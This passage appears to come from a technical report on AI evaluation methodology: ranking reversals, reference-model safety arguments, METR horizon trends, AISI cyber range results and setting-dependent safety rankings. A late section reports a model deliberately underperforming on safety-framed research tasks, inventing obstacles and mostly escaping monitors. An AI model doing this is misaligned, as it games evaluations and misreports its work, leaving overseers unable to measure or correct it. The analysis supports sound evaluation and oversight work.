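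Models can also differ in how much they have practised a type of task, even if they have never seen the test items. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to equalise this practice. They gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks, using separate training questions, and ranked the models before and after. These are some of the ranks on Natural Questions Open, a test of factual questions:

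| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 1 |
| Yi-9B | 7 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-IT | 24 | 4 |
| GPT2-335M | 49 | 57 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 50 | 14 |

Before the extra training, Qwen1.5-14B ranked just below GPT2-335M, a far smaller and older model. After it, the average rank correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. A single component then accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from unequal preparation rather than lasting differences in ability, at least for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

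The method can't remove the advantage of a model that has memorised the test items. It also measures what models can do after further training, which may differ from what they do as released. To check a suspected reversal, an evaluator would train both models on the same set of easy and hard items, then test them on new ones. If the reversal disappears, unequal preparation probably caused it.

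## What a safety evaluation may conclude from a ranking

Safety evaluators can't test every model on every dangerous task, so they often use rankings to judge what they haven't tested. They may accept a new model because it scores no higher than one already accepted, or conclude that a model lacks a capability because it fails a hard test. They may also expect the model that behaves more safely on easy tasks to behave more safely on hard ones. These arguments can fail if the ranking reverses, or if the test can't show the real order.

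### Scoring no higher than an accepted model

The argument for accepting a new model this way has four premises:

1. The earlier model's risk is acceptable.
2. The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on a set of benchmarks.
3. A model that scores no higher on those benchmarks is no more capable of the dangerous tasks.
4. Nothing else about the new model, such as weaker safeguards or access to more tools, makes it more dangerous.

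The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains a version of this argument. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can voluntarily follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks.

The reference model must either have passed a full risk assessment or have reached the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no other good reason to think its risk is unacceptable. For a model that predates the Code, the first premise can therefore be accepted because there is no good evidence against it.

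The new model has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. Its scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The developer must also not know of any difference in architecture, capabilities, safeguards or other features that would materially raise the risk.

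A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk, and the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment.

One strength of the rule is that it covers every score instead of the average, so a low score on one benchmark can't offset a high score on another. If two models were equally capable and the rule allowed no margin of error, the new one would pass all five of a set of benchmarks with independent results only about 3% of the time (1/2⁵). The condition on known differences should also catch some likely causes of a crossing, such as a switch from a standard model to a reasoning model. The Code also calls for developers to include a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information.

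Even so, if the success curves cross, a new model can score no higher than the reference model on the benchmarks and still be more capable of the dangerous tasks. In the first worked example, model A leads model B by 1.8 points on a test with 80% easy items, but A solves 20% of the hard items and B solves 35%. If A is the reference model and B is the new one, B meets the condition on scores. If the dangerous tasks resemble the hard items, the developer would then clear the model that is better at them.

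A safety margin prevents this only if it is large. Under the bound from Sun and colleagues, a lead on one mix of items guarantees a lead on another only if it exceeds L × W. In the example, L is 21 points, and moving from 80% easy items to none gives a W of 0.8. B is therefore guaranteed to be worse than A on hard items only if it scores more than 16.8 points below A on the benchmark. Developers could estimate L from earlier pairs of models, but a pair that includes a new kind of model might have a larger L.

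Comparing the two models separately at each level of difficulty is usually better, because a model that is no better at any level can't be better on any mix of those items. The comparison has to include items as hard as the dangerous tasks, and enough of them to detect a real difference. With 20 hard items, the expected scores are four for A and seven for B, a difference far from statistically significant. A developer who took that to mean B was no better than A would accept B.

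It is safer to set a tolerance in advance and require the upper confidence limit for the new model's lead to fall below it. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and both models solve 20% of the hard items. If each model is tested on a separate sample, the new model would need about 790 hard items to have an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level. That is a lot for a lightweight benchmark, but testing both models on the same items would usually reduce the number.

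### Arguing from an earlier model and a trend

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also starts from an earlier model, but it doesn't require the new model to score lower. It covers two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people. METR had already judged that modest development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to either.

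METR then measured how much Codex-Max had improved on GPT-5. Codex-Max's 50% horizon was 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's, and its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, compared with 26 for GPT-5. These gains were in line with the existing trend, which METR projected forward to estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become in the next six months. In the worst case, the 50% horizon would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

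METR judged that even models with a horizon of nearly 20 hours would be too unreliable to pose either danger. It also expected them to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, because earlier agents had solved hour-long coding problems but made serious mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

If the fitted curves for GPT-5 and Codex-Max crossed, it would weaken this argument only slightly, because both models were far below the level that METR considered dangerous. But the published horizons imply slopes of about 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.82 for Codex-Max, so the curves are nearly parallel and Codex-Max leads at every realistic task length.

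The argument does depend on results from shorter tasks carrying over to much longer ones. METR checked this with two software projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. Codex-Max and an early version of it failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had, although one attempt got notably further. If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

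upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five failures this is 45%, so the check rules out reliable success but not occasional success.

METR also looked for reasons the main result might be too low. Dropping seven faulty tasks and counting cheating as success raised the 50% horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which didn't change the conclusion. A hypothetical agent that matched the best result any agent had achieved on each task would have a horizon of about 10 hours, so the test could measure horizons well above that of Codex-Max. METR relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI for other premises, including that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.

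METR warned that a breakthrough could disrupt the trend. Its later estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, probably at least 16 hours, was above the worst case it had projected for April. This doesn't refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models, because the later estimate also came from a larger set of tasks. It shows why a conclusion based on a trend needs an expiry date, as METR's had.

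### Failing a hard test

When a model fails a hard test, an evaluator may conclude that it lacks the capability. This conclusion assumes that the evaluator gave the model suitable tools and enough tokens, ran the test enough times to see an occasional success, and chose a test no harder than the dangerous task in question.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an example in December 2026 from its Zero Energy test. The test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's design had gone through a security review and that AISI had not planted a way in.

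AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth.

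AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could get the models to do. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended.

Chance can't explain the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Sol. Even if Sol had failed only three times, the p-value against 11 successes in 11 runs would be 0.003. But concluding that Sol had no serious ability to attack computer systems would be wrong. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from an AI security company, gives success rates for the same two models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware:

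| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Sol succeeded about one time in six on the first three levels. Its failure on Zero Energy therefore shows a limit in its ability to carry out a complete attack on a well-protected network, rather than a general lack of skill.

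The table shows no reversal, because Astra leads at every level where either model succeeds. Neither succeeds at the Elite level, so their tie there is almost no evidence about which is more capable. An evaluator who tested only at that level would miss a gap of up to 49 points at other levels. The labels are also a poor difficulty scale for these two models, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

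The number of attempts matters because attackers can keep trying. Twelve failures in 12 attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 22%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. If an attacker can fail on a range without consequence, a few failed runs are poor evidence of safety.

A safety evaluation can reasonably rely on a model's failure when the test is easier than the real task. AISI noted earlier in 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts. Adding these would probably make an attack harder for any model, so one that can't break into the undefended network is unlikely to break into the same network with defences. This reasoning compares two tasks for one model, so it doesn't depend on how models rank against each other.

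Real networks can be easier to attack than the test, so failing on a hardened network like Zero Energy is weak evidence about attacks on a small company with poor security. An evaluator could reasonably conclude from Sol's results that the model didn't reliably compromise a hardened network without human help under the tested conditions. A broader conclusion would require tests on easier networks and serious attempts to get the best performance out of the model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* asks developers to match what relevant attackers could do, for example by adjusting the computing budget, tools and prompts or by training the model further.

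### What partial credit would show

A test that counts only complete success gives the same score to a model that fails at the first step and one that fails at the last. AISI avoided this on an earlier range called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps in sequence, by also reporting the average number of steps completed. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished, so it would have scored zero if only complete success had counted.

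To see how much information partial credit can add, suppose a model has the same chance p of completing each step and stops at its first failure. It finishes all 32 steps with probability p³² and completes p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p) steps on average.

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
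| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

In the table, the first two models would usually both score zero in ten runs, but one gets about twice as far as the other. Complete success can also appear quickly, since a model whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% goes from almost never finishing to finishing most of the time.

Real attacks are less regular than the formula assumes. Under the formula, a model that averages 16 steps would finish about 21% of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, which would happen about 9% of the time if the formula held. This is weak evidence that some later steps were much harder than the early ones. An evaluator should record where each run stopped as well as the average, because many runs stopping at the same step suggests that the model lacks one skill that step requires.

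Partial credit can also change the ranking. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and one model always completes 20 before getting stuck. Another stops after five steps in 70% of its runs and finishes all 32 in the other 30%, for an average of 13.1. The first model has the higher average, but only the second completes the attack. For most security purposes the second is more dangerous, so partial credit should only supplement the rate of complete success.

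On Zero Energy, partial credit could show whether Sol was close to a full compromise or never got past the first defences. Counting steps would be harder there because AISI had not planned a route through the network. Evaluators could instead record milestones that any route is likely to include, such as control of a second machine or access to an administrator's account.

### Behaving more safely on easier tasks

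A model's safer behaviour on easy tasks is a reason to expect safer behaviour on hard tasks only if the same tendencies govern both. The ranking also has to hold under different test settings, and the models have to behave in tests as they do in use.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the character of models' errors changes with difficulty. They split error into two parts:

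error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error. The error would be mostly bias in a model that consistently pursued the wrong goal, and mostly variance in one that caused unpredictable accidents.

If a model passes a test with probability p, the bias term is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and they add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. A model that always fails the same half of the tasks has an error-incoherence of 0%, while one that fails every task half the time has the same failure rate but an error-incoherence of 50%. Hägele and colleagues used this version for coding tasks and a related one, based on the probabilities of the answer options, for multiple-choice questions. They usually took at least 30 samples per question.

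To study model size, they ran Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and grouped the questions by difficulty.

| Questions | Performance as models get larger | Error-incoherence as models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | improves | falls |
| Hardest | improves fastest | stays flat or rises, with a noisy trend |

A larger model can therefore make more consistent errors than a smaller one on easy questions and less consistent errors on hard ones, even though it does better on both. An evaluator who finds that a model fails predictably on easy tasks can't assume that it will also fail predictably on hard ones.

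The evidence for this reversal is modest. The results are noisy, and the study measured difficulty by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned, although that model was one of those compared. Questions it answered inconsistently may have ended up in the hard group, which would raise its error-incoherence there. Reasoning lengths were correlated across model sizes, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

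The link with reasoning length is stronger. In all the settings tested, including coding and safety questions, models were less consistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even within a single question, answers with more reasoning than usual for that question had higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate.

A model can have higher error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, and still behave less erratically overall. If a small model fails 60% of the time and half of that error is variance, variance accounts for 30 percentage points. If a larger model fails 30% of the time and 70% of that error is variance, variance accounts for only 21 points. Error-incoherence can also rise because a model has improved. If a model goes from never solving a set of tasks to solving each one 20% of the time, its error-incoherence on them rises from 0% to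 20%.

Hägele and colleagues predict that failures on hard tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear targets, and they believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. If training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve.

The results support running safety tests many times on hard tasks. An evaluator who runs a task 30 times has a 74% chance of missing a harmful action that occurs in 1% of runs.

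### Safety rankings that depend on test settings

Test settings can reverse a safety ranking even when the questions stay the same. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compared three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five safety-related benchmarks. It varied the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the output and the scoring method, which gave 48 combinations of settings on four benchmarks and 12 on the fifth.

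The flip rate for a pair of models is the share of combinations that gave the less common order, so it can't exceed 50%. The table gives the highest flip rate among the three pairs and how many of the six possible orders of all three models occurred. The last column leaves out a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and the most random output setting, which are less standard choices.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Highest flip rate | Orders found | Highest flip rate, standard settings |
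|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 47.9% | 5 | 40.7% |
| BBQ | social bias | 43.8% | 4 | 40.7% |
| ToxiGen | recognising implicit hate | 35.4% | 5 | 44.4% |
| XSTest | refusing harmless requests | 29.2% | 6 | 33.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 25.0% | 3 | 0% |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the settings. They could do this deliberately to make a particular model look safest, or by accident.

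The flip rates count a lead of any size, so two equally safe models would have a flip rate near 50% from tiny differences alone. High rates therefore don't show that settings reverse large leads. In each of the four TruthfulQA settings that Li and colleagues tested with random samples of the questions, the samples ranked the models in the same order, which suggests that the settings have real effects. The study covers only three small models, so it can't show how common the problem is among leading ones.

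The scoring method made a large difference on TruthfulQA. When Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the answer options, all 12 combinations of the other settings produced the same ranking. When the models wrote their own answers, the highest flip rate was 36.1%.

Testing software can produce differences just as large. Three widely used packages gave the same Qwen model scores up to 21.7 points apart on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, partly because they scored different things under the same benchmark name. If one lab tests model A with one package and another lab tests model B with another, a 20-point difference may come entirely from the software.

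These reversals come from changes in the settings, not the difficulty. But if an easy safety test and a hard one use different settings, that alone could change the models' ranking. Evaluators should choose the settings before seeing the results, use the same ones for both tests, and report how often the ranking stays the same when the settings change.

### When a model deliberately underperforms

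All three arguments assume that a low score reflects what a model can do or how it will behave. This assumption fails if a model deliberately underperforms on some tasks. Measurement invariance also fails, because two models of equal ability no longer have equal chances of success on those tasks.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior.

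A difference of this size can reverse a ranking. If another model completed 13% of the items under either framing, GPT-6 Astra would lead it by 3 percentage points on capabilities research and trail it by 3 on safety research. An item response model with a single ability could not separate the effect of framing from a real difference in skill.

OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and said that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The exact cause is unknown. The study used research tasks, so it doesn't show that the model underperforms on tests of dangerous capabilities.

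If a model deliberately underperformed, even a comparison at every level of difficulty could give the wrong ranking. If B in the worked example deliberately failed 60% of the hard items it could solve, its score on them would fall from 35% to 14%, and it would appear weaker than A at both levels. Adding more items of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

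Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance by giving the model the same tasks under different framings, training it further on the tasks to see whether its score jumps, and reading its reasoning. None of these methods is conclusive. METR looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 records of Codex-Max's reasoning and found none, but described this evidence as weak. The monitor it used had caught 79% of artificial examples in earlier tests.

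### Absolute thresholds and near ties

One reply to these problems is that safety decisions should use absolute thresholds, which don't depend on how other models perform. OpenAI, for example, puts a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

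A model's success is direct evidence of its abilities, so no ranking reversal could weaken the Zero Energy results for the Astra models. When a model fails, the evaluator still has to judge whether it could have succeeded with more attempts or better tools. Before Astra's release, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards as a precaution once it could no longer rule out the Critical level.

Whether a model crosses a threshold on a benchmark score also depends on the test's mix of easy and hard items. In the first worked example, a threshold of 75% on the test with 80% easy items would flag A, at 76.0%, and clear B, at 74.2%, although B is much better at the hard items. The threshold should apply to scores on items that resemble the dangerous tasks.

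Another reply is that reversals rarely matter because most involve near ties. When the study of model families rebuilt five benchmarks, near ties did change order far more often than other pairs. If two models really are about equally capable, it makes little difference which one an evaluator treats as stronger.

Two models can nearly tie on a whole test and still differ widely on its hard items. A and B tie at 70.0% when about 71% of the items are easy, but B leads by 15 points on the hard ones. A near tie is therefore reassuring only if the models are also close on the hardest relevant items. Safety evaluators are especially likely to face close comparisons, since a developer's new model may differ only slightly from its last one, so the reversal rate among all pairs on a leaderboard understates their risk of seeing a reversal.

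### Matching the conclusion to the diagnosis

How much an evaluator can conclude depends on what caused the apparent reversal. If more than one diagnosis fits, the evaluator should draw only the conclusions that all of them allow.

| Diagnosis | What the evaluation may conclude | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The order is uncertain at one or both levels. The models are not necessarily equal. | New items at both levels, with enough of them to detect the smallest gap that would matter |
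| Ceiling or floor | The test can't rank these models at that level. Failure by both doesn't show that either is safe. | Harder items at a ceiling. At a floor, easier items, more attempts and partial credit |
| Second ability | The order holds only for items that need a similar mix of abilities. A low score on one ability doesn't clear a model on another. | Easy and hard items for each ability, with separate scores, and a full assessment of any dangerous ability on which the new model leads |
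| Run conditions | The order holds only for the tested token limit, number of attempts, tools, prompt and scoring. | Both models under the same conditions, then each under the best conditions that a likely user or attacker could provide |
| Deliberate underperformance | The score shows at least what the model can do, but not the most it can do. A low score can't clear it. | Matched tasks under different framings, further training on the tasks, and a review of the model's reasoning |
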